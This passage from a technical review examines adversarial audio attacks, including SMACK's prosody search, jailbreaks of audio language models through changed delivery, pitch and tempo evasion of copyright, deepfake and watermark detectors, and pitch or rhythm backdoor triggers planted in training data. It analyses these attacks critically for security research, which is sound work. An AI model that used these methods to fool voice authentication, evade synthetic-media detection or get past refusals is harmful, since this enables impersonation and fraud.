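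Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat the 96 attempts as independent. The attempts involved only six enrolled voices and three devices, so one unusually easy voice could have affected many results. Also, as in the transfer experiment, the carriers had limits that can't be compared directly.

More seriously, the table includes no version with the same background sounds at their original pitch. The full method shifts the pitch of background sounds, and the version it is compared with shifts the pitch of copies of the speech. The 20-point difference between them is therefore evidence that a brook or a hailstorm makes a better carrier than the speaker's own voice. It doesn't show that a brook works better five semitones up than unshifted. The file tests lack this comparison as well.

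The pitch search could also make the shifted sounds seem more effective than they are. It chooses the best of up to 51 settings for every recording, and if the attacker estimates each setting's performance from only a few clips, some settings will look good by chance. A fair comparison would run the complete method twice on fresh test clips, once with the pitch search and once with every shift fixed at zero. Reliably detecting a 10-point drop from 53% would require about 390 clips per version, four times as many as Duan and colleagues played.

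They conclude that synthetic training speech, pitch-shifted background sounds and the group of surrogates contribute about equally, at 21 to 22 points each. These contributions total 65 points, more than the attack's entire success rate, so they can't be separate shares of it. Their sizes also depend on what the researchers substitute for the part they remove. Replacing the six mixed surrogates with a single one lowers the success rate by about 21 points, but replacing them with six of the same type lowers it by only 7 to 9.

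### Attacks on newer recognisers

Later experiments suggest that noise did badly in the component test because of the surrogate models used to build it. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) attacked four neural recognisers, including ECAPA-TDNN and the newer RawNet3, which learns directly from the waveform. When they built noise on three of the models and tested it on the fourth, the fourth accepted the wrong person in 66.7% to 88.9% of cases. With only one surrogate, the rate varied from 11.2% to 78.2%, depending on the pair of models.

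Wang and colleagues then played the clips in a soundproof studio, 0.3 metres from the microphone, using three loudspeakers and three phones. Success against the unseen models fell by 6 to 13 percentage points, to between about 58% and 80%. That is well above the 29% that noise achieved on the smart speakers, even though Wang and colleagues allowed only a fifth as much change to any one sample.

Their attacker had important advantages. The search used the target's actual enrolment recording, whereas Duan and colleagues relied on synthetic speech made from an eight-second sample. All four recognisers were trained on the same large speech collection, so the surrogates probably resembled the target more closely than any home-made model resembles a commercial device. The phones only recorded the sound, which the researchers then passed to their own models. The two sets of results therefore can't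 be used to rank noise against background sounds, but they show that noise can transfer well when the surrogates are good.

Wang and colleagues also recovered some of the loss from playback. They trained a network to predict how a clip would sound after a particular loudspeaker and phone had processed it, and included that prediction in the search. With ECAPA-TDNN as the unseen model, the success rate after playback rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. With RawNet3, it rose only from 79.5% to 80.8%. Duan and colleagues describe no step to prepare their clips for playback.

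White-box attacks remain effective on recent networks. Park and Kim (2026), in *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition*, confined the perturbation to the louder parts of the speech spectrum, where the voice helps hide it. Error rates on ECAPA-TDNN and two other networks rose from 0.01–6.4% to 42–44%. Ordinary noise attacks raised them almost as much, so the mask's main benefit was better sound quality.

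The work closest to the 2023 method, *SceneGuard* (2025), has the opposite purpose. It adds background noise to a person's recordings to protect the voice from cloning. It uses sounds that suit the scene, such as traffic behind speech recorded in a street, and adjusts their loudness from moment to moment, but not their pitch, until the voice's ECAPA similarity to the original falls. According to *SceneGuard*, speech-enhancement programs tend to preserve noise that belongs in the scene. An attacker could benefit from the same tendency, although hail would be out of place behind a command spoken in a living room.

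Recognisers have become better at coping with accidental noise. Borodin and colleagues cut their error rate on degraded recordings from 7.21% to 1.99% by training on far more speakers and on speech altered by codecs and other processing. Such training might weaken an attack hidden in ordinary background sounds. But an attacker selects and weights those sounds to push the score towards one person, which random background noise does not do.

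Some attacks no longer need a carrier. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate complete utterances and use the recogniser's similarity scores to steer them towards the enrolled voice. They reached a success rate of up to 91.65% with 50 queries and no recording of the victim. The attacker must be able to read the scores, which smart speakers don't expose, and the result isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense because it doesn't have to resemble an original clip. For a verification service that returns scores, however, this attack may be a more pressing concern than one that takes 25,000 steps to mix the sounds of brooks and hail.

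## Changing how a sentence is spoken instead of adding a sound

SMACK, which Yu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, also generates complete utterances, but each one must repeat the words of an existing recording in a voice meant to match the original speaker's. The attacker controls only the delivery, such as which words rise in pitch and how long each syllable lasts.

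### The generator

The generator is a text-to-speech model that Yu and colleagues adapted and trained on about 1,000 hours of English speech. It produces a new clip

x* = G(t₀, x₀, p)

where t₀ is the text of the original sentence, x₀ is the original recording and p is a list of numbers that sets the delivery. The text fixes the words. From the recording, the generator extracts a single embedding that represents the speaker's voice. Both stay the same throughout the attack, and the attacker searches only for p.

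The generator combines the numbers in p, which aren't semitones or milliseconds, with a codebook of prosody patterns it learned in training. The result describes the delivery from moment to moment. An attention module matches this description to the text, and a decoder turns the two into a waveform. A longer p allows more changes within the same sentence, so the best length varies from one sentence to another.

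The output contains none of the original waveform, so the clip sounds like the original speaker only as far as the embedding captures the voice and the decoder can reproduce it. The design also doesn't guarantee that the codebook contains only pitch and timing. If some of its patterns also alter timbre, the search can exploit that.

### Searching for a delivery

The attacker doesn't know in advance how many numbers p needs. SMACK therefore starts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a group of candidate vectors, generates a clip from each, and makes new candidates by combining the best ones and changing them at random. A standard genetic algorithm keeps all candidates the same length. Yu and colleagues added a step that inserts or deletes values at random positions, with equal probability. The number of values it changes is

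Δl = ⌈r · e^(−n/c) · l⌉

where l is the vector's current length, n counts the rounds so far, r and c are settings, and the brackets mean rounding up. With l = 40 and r = 0.1, the step changes four values at the start, two when n = c and one when n = 3c. The search can thus try very different lengths early on without wrecking a good candidate later. Inserted values have the same average and spread as those already in the vector, which makes an abrupt change of delivery less likely.

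Once a candidate scores well enough, SMACK fixes its length and refines its values. It tries K slightly different versions, adding random noise uₖ to the vector each time, and estimates the slope of the loss L as

(1 / σK) · Σₖ L(p + σuₖ) · uₖ

where σ is the size of the nudges. Duan and colleagues used a similar trial-and-error method to weight their background sounds, but they ran every trial on their own surrogates. SMACK submits each trial to the target, so every one costs a query.

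### Measuring progress from a transcript

A speech recogniser gives the attacker only a transcript, so the loss has to measure how far a wrong transcript is from the wanted one. Counting changes of spelling is a poor guide. Turning "book" into "back" takes two edits and so does turning it into "ok", but "back" sounds much more like "book". SMACK combines spelling with sound:

L = w₁ · E(t*, t) / (len t* + len t) + w₂ · D(t*, t) − w₃ · S(t*, t)

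t* is the current transcript, t is the target transcript, and E is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. D measures how much the phonemes differ in their phonetic features, with an extra penalty for swapping a vowel and a consonant. S measures how interchangeable the phonemes are in practice. Yu and colleagues estimated S from a pronouncing dictionary by counting how often one phoneme replaces another in alternative pronunciations of the same word. E still helps with words that sound alike, such as "right" and "write".

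For a speaker recogniser, the loss is simpler:

L = max(θ, highest score of any other enrolled speaker) − score of the target speaker

In the earlier example, where the stranger had to raise Ben's score from 0.38 to the threshold of 0.60, the loss starts at 0.22, and the attack succeeds when the loss reaches zero. The attacker doesn't know θ but can narrow it down. If the system rejects a clip that scores 0.55 and accepts one that scores 0.65, θ lies between them, and the search uses 0.60 until more results narrow the range. This works only if the system returns scores as well as decisions.

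Both versions also include NISQA's prediction of speech quality. As printed, the formula adds this score to a total that the search minimises, which would favour poor speech quality. Duan and colleagues made the same mistake with their own quality score. The printed update rule also moves p towards a higher loss when it should lower it. The program presumably has the right signs, since the finished clips averaged about 3.3 out of 5 on NISQA and the attack usually worked.

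### Results on speech recognisers

Yu and colleagues took 500 recordings of short sentences and made five target phrases for each by replacing some or all of the words with others of the same part of speech. An attack succeeded only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly.

| Speech recogniser | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CMU Sphinx | 79.7% | 1,386 |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 88.3% | 1,275 |
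| Google | 81.8% | 1,149 |
| iFlytek | 90.6% | 908 |
| Microsoft Azure | 84.2% | 1,067 |
| Average | 84.9% | 1,157 |

The results for the commercial services describe them as they were around 2022.

On 100 of the same tasks, an earlier noise attack needed an average of 9,620 queries. Duan and colleagues give a figure of about 300,000 for that attack. Query counts evidently depend heavily on the task, so it isn't safe to compare figures from different papers.

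The success rate fell as the target phrase became less similar to the original in spelling or sound. The generator always receives the original text, so it still produces speech based on the original words. Changing the delivery can shorten a vowel or weaken a consonant enough that the recogniser outputs a similar-sounding word, but it can't easily create a sound with no counterpart in the sentence. A noise attack has more freedom to create such a sound because it can add energy at any frequency in any frame.

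Overlap in the stressed phonemes often helped more than overlap in phonemes generally. However, overlap was not always necessary. Yu and colleagues got a recogniser to transcribe "Like who" as "What's wrong", although by their measure the two phrases have no similar phonemes.

*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* also reports that SMACK is limited to false transcripts that resemble the true words.

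Yu and colleagues also targeted six voice commands and succeeded 87.7% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for a three-word command and 73.3% for a five-word one. These rates are hard to interpret because the attack depends so much on similarity and the paper doesn't list the starting sentences.

### Results on speaker recognisers

SMACK succeeded 99.2% of the time against two speaker recognisers, with an average of 848 queries. That rate is consistent with two failures in 240 attempts. In both failures, the recogniser accepted the clip but attributed it to another enrolled speaker. Attacks took more queries when the original speaker and the target differed in gender (about 926 on average, compared with 772 when they were the same gender), but succeeded just as often.

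Both recognisers were older statistical models with only five enrolled speakers, and the attacker could see their scores. Under similar conditions, the noise attack FakeBob succeeded 99.0% of the time with 1,766 queries. That left almost no room to improve on the success rate, so SMACK's advantage was in needing fewer queries and perhaps in how the audio sounded.

It's less obvious why changing the delivery could make one person pass for another. Carbonneau and colleagues found that modern speaker embeddings capture speech rate and pitch variation poorly. Older models may depend more on these features. The codebook may also have changed the timbre, and re-synthesising the speech could have blurred the original voice before the search began.

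Yu and colleagues don't report how the recognisers scored re-synthesised clips with an ordinary delivery. They also don't measure how far pitch, timing and formants moved in the successful clips. Without these measurements, the 99.2% can't be credited to prosody alone.

### Played through a loudspeaker

Yu and colleagues played the clips in a room of about four by five metres and recorded them with four phones. The table compares SMACK with FakeBob and with the earlier noise attack on speech recognisers.

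| Distance | SMACK | FakeBob | Earlier noise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 56.8% | 33.7% | 23.6% |
| 100 cm | 44.0% | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| 150 cm | 38.1% | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| 200 cm | 30.4% | 12.8% | 4.7% |

They suggest that SMACK survived playback better because it doesn't depend on fine adjustments to individual samples, which echoes and loudspeakers easily disturb. Changes such as a lengthened vowel remain after the sound crosses a room.

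The room also made recognition of unmanipulated speech less accurate. At 200 centimetres, the speech recognisers correctly transcribed 56.7% of 117 ordinary clips, and the speaker recognisers identified 64.2%. SMACK's 30.4% is about half of each figure, so a good part of the decline was unrelated to the attack.

Predicting the room's effect and including it in the search raised SMACK's success rate to 64.7% at 50 centimetres, but made no difference at 200 centimetres. White noise about as loud as the clip cut the success rate to 12.3% without this prediction and 16.3% with it.

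SMACK replaces the sentence instead of adding a sound to it, so an attacker also has to play the whole clip and can't add a perturbation to someone's live speech.

### How natural the clips sounded

For the listening study, Yu and colleagues recruited 168 people without telling them its purpose. The participants wrote down what they heard and rated the quality of each clip from 1 to 5. They got 4.7% of the words wrong in the SMACK clips and rated them 3.58 on average, compared with 2.2% and 3.77 for the original recordings. For clips from Carlini and Wagner's noise attack, the word error rate was 18.8% and the average rating was 1.89.

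The participants heard only four SMACK clips in this part of the study. With 168 listeners, the average for those four is fairly precise, but they are a small sample of what the attack produces. The researchers didn't pick only the best-sounding clips, since they included clips made for the voice commands, where NISQA had predicted lower quality.

The comparison with noise may make SMACK look better than it is. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the noise was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, and noise that quiet would rarely make people miss nearly a fifth of the words. Yu and colleagues probably used louder noise, but they don't give its level.

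In another part of the study, participants seldom mistook a SMACK clip for the person it was meant to impersonate. They heard the clip alongside a real recording of that person and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They were wrong or unsure 7.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% for ordinary recordings of two different people.

SMACK is also supposed to preserve the original speaker's voice, but nobody in this test compared the clips with the original speaker. The closest evidence comes from Duan and colleagues, whose 45 volunteers rated SMACK 4.61 out of 7 for similarity to the original when the target had the same gender. That suggests the voice was recognisable but noticeably changed.

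The survey may not show whether the delivery sounded natural, because it asked people to rate "quality", and a clean recording with the stress on the wrong word might still score well. NISQA could have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues call the clips' average NISQA score of 3.31 comparable to normal speech, but they compare it with 3.37 for a different collection of emotional speech rather than with the recordings they altered.

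A search that optimises NISQA may also find clips that NISQA overrates. Duan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 for speech with altered pitch and rhythm, which is a reason for caution. It isn't strong evidence against SMACK, because their listeners rated similarity rather than quality and their samples didn't come from a speech generator.

Listeners in the SMACK study rated its clips slightly above the NISQA average, so the NISQA scores do not appear inflated. The study provides decent evidence that the clips were clear and easy to understand, but much less evidence that the way the person spoke would sound normal to a listener.

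### The 2023 re-test

Duan and colleagues got far lower success rates for SMACK when they compared it with their own attack later that year. The table shows results for the two types of older model that both studies tested, when the original speaker and the target had the same gender.

| Task and recogniser | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification, GMM-UBM | 100% | 44.2% |
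| Closed-set identification, i-vector-PLDA | 100% | 48.3% |
| Open-set identification, GMM-UBM | 100% | 9.2% |
| Open-set identification, i-vector-PLDA | 95% | 8.3% |
| Verification, GMM-UBM | 100% | 11.7% |
| Verification, i-vector-PLDA | 100% | 9.2% |

The paper gives an average of 29.9% for same-gender pairs across all four recognisers and three tasks, although its twelve individual results average 25.0%. The published average for different-gender pairs is 16.9%. On smart speakers, SMACK succeeded in 8 of 48 same-gender attempts (16.7%) and 6 of 48 different-gender attempts (12.5%).

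SMACK may have contributed nothing to the verification results. Its success rate was 11.7% against the GMM-UBM model and 9.2% against the i-vector model. In the same experiment, those models accepted 10.0% and 12.3%, respectively, of unaltered recordings from people who weren't enrolled.

Limited access to the target is a likely reason for the drop. Duan and colleagues list SMACK as an attack that needs about 1,000 queries and the target's scores, but they don't report in their paper or conference slides how many queries they allowed it or whether it saw any scores. FakeBob, which also relies on scores, fell from 99.0% in the original SMACK study to 11.3% in the re-test. Both query-based attacks lost most of their effect, so they probably had few queries or none, though different settings or enrolled speakers could account for part of the drop.

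SMACK can't have run as designed on the smart speakers, because those devices don't expose their scores. The researchers must have made the clips another way, most likely on a different model, and then played them to the device. The 16.7% would then measure transfer. This also helps explain the gap between that figure and the 56.8% that Yu and colleagues reported at the same distance, because their search had queried the recognisers they were attacking.

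The re-test therefore shows little about how SMACK performs against a service that returns scores and allows a thousand queries. It's the more relevant result for a device that does neither, and SMACK looks weak there. The comparison was also uneven because the rival attack of Duan and colleagues had eight seconds of the target's speech, which SMACK doesn't use.

### Delivery and audio language models

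Audio language models answer spoken requests directly, so the delivery can affect the answer even if the model recognises every word. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) tested this with 95 requests that a model should refuse. Qian and Li synthesised each request in a neutral delivery and five others, keeping the words the same. One model, Qwen2-Audio, complied with 4 requests (4.2%) in the neutral delivery and with 44 (46.3%) in at least one of the six deliveries.

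These figures compare one attempt with six. If six attempts, each with a 4.2% chance of success, were independent, about 23% of requests would succeed at least once without any change of delivery. Comparing single attempts is fairer, and each of the five other deliveries succeeded between 29.5% and 40.0% of the time. One of the five used a different voice, but leaving it out still gave 40 successes out of 95. Emotional wording in a flat delivery produced only 11 successes.

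GPT-4o was less susceptible and complied with 15 of the 95 requests across the six deliveries. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Qian and Li worked mostly with synthetic English speech, but a small trial with three human speakers gave success rates of 32% and 42% for two of the deliveries. Each delivery changed several features of the voice at once, so the results can't separate the effect of pitch from that of pace or voice quality.

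## Pitch and tempo changes against music and synthetic-audio detectors

Copyright detectors identify a particular recording, rather than a speaker or the words spoken. Most are proprietary, and the best-known public design is the one behind the phone app Shazam. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) rebuilt that design as a small neural network so that they could use gradients to attack it.

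### How a fingerprint match breaks

The system computes a spectrogram and keeps only its peaks, the points with more energy than their surroundings. It pairs each peak with several later ones and stores three numbers for each pair:

(f₁, f₂, t₂ − t₁)

The system describes each pair of peaks by their two frequencies and the time between them. It looks up each set of three values in an index of known recordings and reports a match if enough sets match the same song. An excerpt can start anywhere in the song, because the time between two peaks doesn't depend on when the recording began. Noise and compression usually leave the strongest peaks in place.

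Suppose a song has a peak at 880 Hz and another at 1,320 Hz half a second later, and the system rounds frequencies to 16 Hz and times to 32 milliseconds. Raising the song by one semitone moves the peaks to about 932 and 1,398 Hz, which is three and five steps away, so the lookup fails. Playing it 10% faster at the same pitch shortens the interval by 45 milliseconds, and the lookup fails again. Some pairs survive, because a semitone moves a 100 Hz peak by only 6 Hz, and a 10% change of tempo shortens a 100-millisecond interval by only 9 milliseconds. So the match weakens gradually as the change gets larger.

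*A local fingerprinting approach for audio copy detection* (2013) describes Shazam's fingerprints as highly robust to compression and noise but not to tempo changes or pitch shifts. Later designs use ratios between the times and frequencies of peaks in the audio. If three peaks occur at 0, 0.4 and 1 second, the first interval is 40% of the total, and it stays 40% when the song plays faster. A pitch shift likewise preserves the ratios between frequencies. According to *Audio Denoising for Robust Audio Fingerprinting* (2022), two systems published in 2014 applied this idea to groups of three and four peaks, and the groups of four gave much more specific fingerprints.

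These systems work less well on short clips or large changes. *PeakNetFP* (Cortès-Sebastià, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the three-peak system identified fewer than a third of its queries after an 8% tempo change. The four-peak system averaged 92.9% on ten-second queries at 70% to 130% of the original tempo, but only 28.1% on 2.5-second queries. Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues instead trained a network on pairs of original and stretched clips, using only the 256 strongest peaks in each second. Its top match was correct more than 90% of the time at tempos from half to double the original. They didn't test pitch shifts.

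Copyright detectors are also at a disadvantage because most uploads contain no protected music, and the operator has to set a cautious threshold to avoid flagging them. Saadatpanah and colleagues point out that the attacker can also upload the file directly, without playing it through a loudspeaker into a microphone.

### Pitch, rhythm and timbre at the same predicted damage

In their 2022 music study, Duan and colleagues compared three ways of evading YouTube's detector. They changed pitch by moving the song's notes by a random frequency, rhythm by speeding the notes up or slowing them down at a random rate, and timbre by having one randomly chosen instrument play the same notes. To make the comparison fair, they matched the clips in each round on qDev, the predicted listener rating from 0 (no difference) to 5 (very noisy). The table shows how many of 64 clips escaped detection.

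| qDev | Pitch | Rhythm | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 (9%) | 5 (8%) | 9 (14%) |
| 2.5 | 13 (20%) | 10 (16%) | 20 (31%) |
| 3.5 | 19 (30%) | 18 (28%) | 31 (48%) |
| 4.5 | 25 (39%) | 35 (55%) | 45 (70%) |

Timbre had the most successes at all four qDev levels. Its lead at 1.5 was only three or four clips, which could easily be chance, but over all the levels it succeeded 105 times in 256, compared with 68 for rhythm and 63 for pitch, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The order of pitch and rhythm is less certain. Pitch was ahead by one to three clips at the lower levels and behind by ten at the highest, and chance would produce a gap of ten about one time in fourteen.

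The damage is equal only as measured by qDev, which is unreliable for tempo changes. If qDev underestimated the damage from these changes, the rhythm clips sounded worse than the others in the same row.

Duan and colleagues also gave each perturbation a random energy, which suggests that they mixed the altered notes into the song and left the original playing. In that case, the detector could still find most of the song's own peaks, and the new notes could only crowd some of them out or reduce the proportion that matched. We could then infer little from the 9% to 39% for pitch about a song shifted as a whole.

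### The optimised timbre attack

The results support Duan and colleagues' earlier decision, made for other reasons, to add a second instrument playing the same notes. The second instrument has different harmonics, so it adds new peaks to the spectrogram while hardly changing the melody or timing. Changing one feature a lot and the others very little also keeps qDev low.

The main attack plays up to seven instruments quietly beneath the song. It first cuts the clip into six pieces where the timbre changes most. For each piece, it divides a fixed total weight among the instruments in steps of one tenth, which gives 8,008 possible mixtures. It then looks for the mixture with the lowest qDev that still gets past a surrogate detector. The surrogate uses the Shazam design, with thresholds set roughly from YouTube's decisions.

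The researchers uploaded 240 clips for each attack they compared. Their own attack reached a 20% success rate at an average qDev of 1.64 and 80% at 2.53. The noise attack by Saadatpanah and colleagues needed 2.70 and nearly 4 for the same rates, and a version that hid the noise under louder sounds needed 2.30 and 3.60. Google, which owns YouTube, decided not to track the finding as a security bug and said that it removes copyrighted material when the owner asks. These results describe the detector as it was around 2022.

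Random timbre changes escaped detection only 31% of the time at a qDev of 2.5, so the full method more than doubled the success rate at about the same predicted damage. Using several instruments explains only part of this gain. When the researchers allowed only one instrument at a time, the optimised attack still succeeded on 78% of clips at a qDev of 2.89, while random choices succeeded on 48% at a qDev of 3.5.

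Nobody optimised pitch or rhythm changes in the same way. Duan and colleagues say that both could be optimised, alone or together with timbre, but that the search would be more complex. Their table therefore ranks three kinds of random change. If careful selection helped pitch as much as it helped timbre, an optimised pitch attack would easily beat random timbre changes. But selection might help pitch much less, because a note moved to a new pitch tends to clash with the original, while another instrument playing the same note doesn't.

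### Shifting AI-generated music

Streaming services also need to know whether a song is AI-generated, and simply shifting the whole track is often enough to fool the detector. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed 25,000 real tracks through the kind of decoder that music generators use to turn compressed codes or spectrograms into sound. They trained a network to tell the originals from the reconstructions, and it was 99.8% accurate on unaltered audio. The table shows the share of each kind of audio that the network labelled correctly after random changes it had not seen in training.

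| Audio | Unaltered | Pitch shifted by up to 2 semitones | Tempo 80–120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodec, three settings | 99.7–100% | 1.1–1.2% | 72.5–76.4% |
| DAC, three settings | 99.3–99.7% | 1.7–3.1% | 79.1–84.4% |
| GriffinMel, two settings | 99.8–100% | 97.5–99.3% | 72.2–83.4% |
| Musika | 100% | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Real music | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Overall accuracy under pitch shifting was 66.6%, but the network failed almost completely on two of the four decoder families. Tests with only GriffinMel and Musika would have shown hardly any problem. The network still labeled real music correctly, so it seems to rely on traces of a decoder and to label audio "real" when it detects none.

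Dugelay and colleagues explain that such traces can come from decoders, many of which build up a waveform in stages. Each stage leaves small energy peaks at frequencies that depend on the network's design. A shift of two semitones moves every peak by about 12%, away from its frequency in the detector's training data. Stretching a track at constant pitch weakens the peaks but leaves them at the same frequencies, which fits the milder losses in the last column.

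Their own detector allows for the movement. A change of speed by a factor α multiplies each frequency f by α, and

log(αf) = log f + log α

so on a logarithmic axis the whole pattern of peaks slides sideways without changing shape. The detector slides a learned template along the axis and takes the best fit. The position of the best fit also reveals how much someone changed the speed, with an average error of 0.0004 on tracks from the commercial generator Suno v5.

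The next table compares this design with an earlier detector that expects peaks at fixed frequencies. Each test track's speed was multiplied by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.4. The share of Suno tracks caught is calculated from the precision and F1 scores that Dugelay and colleagues report. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random generated track a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

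| Design | Trained on | Generated tracks caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequencies | Unaltered tracks | under 1% | 0.745 |
| Fixed frequencies | Speed-changed tracks | 60% | 0.817 |
| Sliding template | Unaltered tracks | 58% | 0.986 |
| Sliding template | Speed-changed tracks | 98% | 0.997 |

Retraining the older design recovered only part of the loss and worsened its performance on unaltered music, where its F1 score (which combines precision with the share caught) fell from 0.998 to 0.885. After the same training, the new design scored 0.993 on unaltered music. It did less well on another generator, Udio, catching about 78% of the speed-changed tracks. Afchar and colleagues, by contrast, report that fine-tuning their network on altered audio reliably restored high accuracy, but they give no figures.

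The sliding template caught only about 16% of Suno tracks after pitch shifting at constant tempo. Dugelay and colleagues don't state the size of the shifts. The AUC was still 0.963, so the generated tracks mostly scored higher than the real ones but fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more real tracks as generated.

### Shifting synthetic speech

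Detectors of synthetic speech are at least as fragile. Uddin and colleagues tested twelve of them on five datasets, with pitch shifts from one semitone to an octave. The average AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.57 for detectors that work on the raw waveform and from 0.86 to 0.50 for those that use spectrograms. These averages pool all the shifts, so it is unclear whether one semitone is enough or whether the octave shifts caused most of the drop. The drop also varied by dataset. On ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, the average AUC of the waveform detectors fell only from 0.98 to 0.90.

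The published AUC and equal error rate also can't both be right for several of the spectrogram detectors. One has an AUC of 0.54 and an equal error rate of 0.23, but an equal error rate that low implies an AUC of at least 0.59. The average of 0.50 is therefore less reliable than it looks.

Uddin and colleagues retrained four of the better detectors on altered speech. After retraining, the two waveform models averaged 0.76 on altered speech, compared with 0.81 on unaltered speech before retraining. The two spectrogram models averaged 0.83, compared with 0.89. The averages after retraining cover noise, filtering and optimised attacks as well as pitch shifts, so they don't show how much retraining reduced the loss from pitch shifting.

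Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*, tested pitch and tempo separately. They compared two detectors (AASIST and a version of it built on a large pretrained speech model) with two watermarks (Timbre and AudioSeal). A watermark is an inaudible message that one program adds to a recording and another can later find. In this test, real and synthetic speech carried different messages. The table gives equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019; a rate of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

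| Change | AASIST | Pretrained AASIST | Timbre watermark | AudioSeal watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tempo 0.5–2.0 | 66.5% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Pitch, up to 5 semitones | 66.1% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 47.3% |

Pitch shifting made all four detectors useless. They also failed when only the tempo changed. The music detector of Afchar and colleagues did not, but it was tested on a much narrower range of tempo changes. The phase vocoder may be part of the cause, because it smears consonants and leaves other faults in real speech that a detector could mistake for signs of synthesis.

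Much smaller tempo changes can still cause errors in audio language models. The "Time & Pitch" test by Nguyen and colleagues stretches or compresses the recording by 5% or 10% and moves up to two seconds of audio from one end to the other. Despite its name, the test doesn't shift pitch. The five models were wrong on 16% to 48% of the altered clips when they gave only a verdict, and on 34% to 51% when they also gave reasons. Moving the audio leaves an abrupt join in the recording, so the tempo change may not have caused all of these errors.

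### Watermarks

The Timbre watermark shows why tempo and pitch changes can have such different effects. It hides its message in the strength of particular frequencies, separately in each frame. Stretching the recording spreads the frames out, but a program that averages over them still finds the message. A pitch shift moves the message to frequencies the program doesn't check. AudioSeal was trained on changes similar to both, but it withstood only the stretching.

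Other tests mostly agree. In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025), pitch shifting cut the detection rates of three speech watermarks to 17%, 4% and zero, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A fourth fell to 71% and a fifth stayed at 100%. Time stretching left the five, in the same order, at 100%, 35%, 44%, 74% and 100%. A survey, *SoK* (2025), found that accuracy dropped sharply for every watermark it tested as the pitch moved away from the original, while stretching steadily weakened two of them, SilentCipher and FSVC. A watermark can survive a pitch shift, as the fifth one in the first study did, but an operator can't assume that a given watermark will.

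### Editing or attack

None of these plain shifts required a surrogate model, a query or a gradient. The researchers set the size of each shift in advance or drew it at random. Uddin and colleagues nevertheless list pitch shifting among their attacks. Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) built *MUSEBENCH*, a collection of 361,166 tracks for testing detectors of AI-generated music. They class pitch and time shifts as ordinary post-processing, along with equalisation and loudness adjustment, and put optimised perturbations in a separate group.

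That classification is more useful to an evaluator. DJs change tempo to match one song to the next, and Dugelay and colleagues mention the sped-up songs of the nightcore genre and of TikTok videos. A detector that fails on such material is not robust to common editing and will make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive it, so its operator needs to fix that before worrying about attackers who build models.

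The distinction also matters when judging claims about attacks. A random shift of up to two semitones already gets about 99% of the Encodec audio past the network of Afchar and colleagues, so an optimised pitch attack with the same success rate would have gained nothing from optimisation. To show that optimisation helped, a researcher would need to test random shifts of the same size, made with the same software, on the same clips and report the difference. Passing a random test doesn't make a detector secure, either. Dugelay and colleagues drew their speed changes at random, but an attacker who could query the detector would keep trying changes until one worked.

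## Pitch and rhythm as hidden triggers in training data

The attacks described so far target a finished model. A backdoor attack starts earlier, when the attacker slips altered recordings into the training data. Each poisoned recording has the same kind of alteration, called the trigger, and a false label. Suppose 200 clips of various spoken words all have raised pitch and the label "left". The network can reduce its training error by learning that raised pitch means "left". It still recognises ordinary speech about as well as a network trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem. But anyone can make the model answer "left" by raising the pitch of another word.

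In symbols, the attacker replaces M of the N training pairs (x, y) with

(T(x), y*)

where T is the alteration and y* is the label the attacker wants. M/N is the poisoning rate. The success rate is the share of altered test clips that the model labels y*, leaving out clips that truly belong to that class.

An attacker who targets a trained model usually has to tailor the adversarial perturbation to a particular recording, using gradients, queries or a surrogate model. With a backdoor, the attacker can use the same pitch shift on recordings they have never heard, without a search. This requires access to the training data, which is plausible when a developer downloads public recordings or pays another company to train the model.

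### Raised pitch and borrowed voices

*Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a pitch trigger on networks that recognise one-word commands. The researchers raised the pitch of each poisoned clip by five semitones and inserted a high tone lasting a tenth of a second at the clip's loudest point, where the speech helps to hide it. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time across four networks and two sets of commands. Accuracy on clean speech fell by less than one percentage point.

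The attack could also work with a pitch rise alone, without the tone. On the ten-word set, a rise of one semitone succeeded 5% to 38% of the time, depending on the network. The range was 46% to 79% for three semitones, 73% to 86% for five, and 82% to 89% for seven. Larger shifts are easier for the network to learn, but also for people to hear. *PBSM* (2022), an earlier paper on the same method, settled on five semitones after attack trials and "testing with human ears", but didn't give listening results.

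The 2023 study also used timbre as a trigger. A voice-conversion program made the poisoned clips sound as if one particular person had spoken them, and the networks learned to associate that voice with the false label. The attack succeeded 92% to 99.6% of the time.

### The case for rhythm

In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that a pitch tracker can expose a trigger that raises the pitch, and a speaker verifier can expose one that changes the voice. Changing the rhythm leaves the words and the voice intact, and they consider syllable lengths hard to measure precisely.

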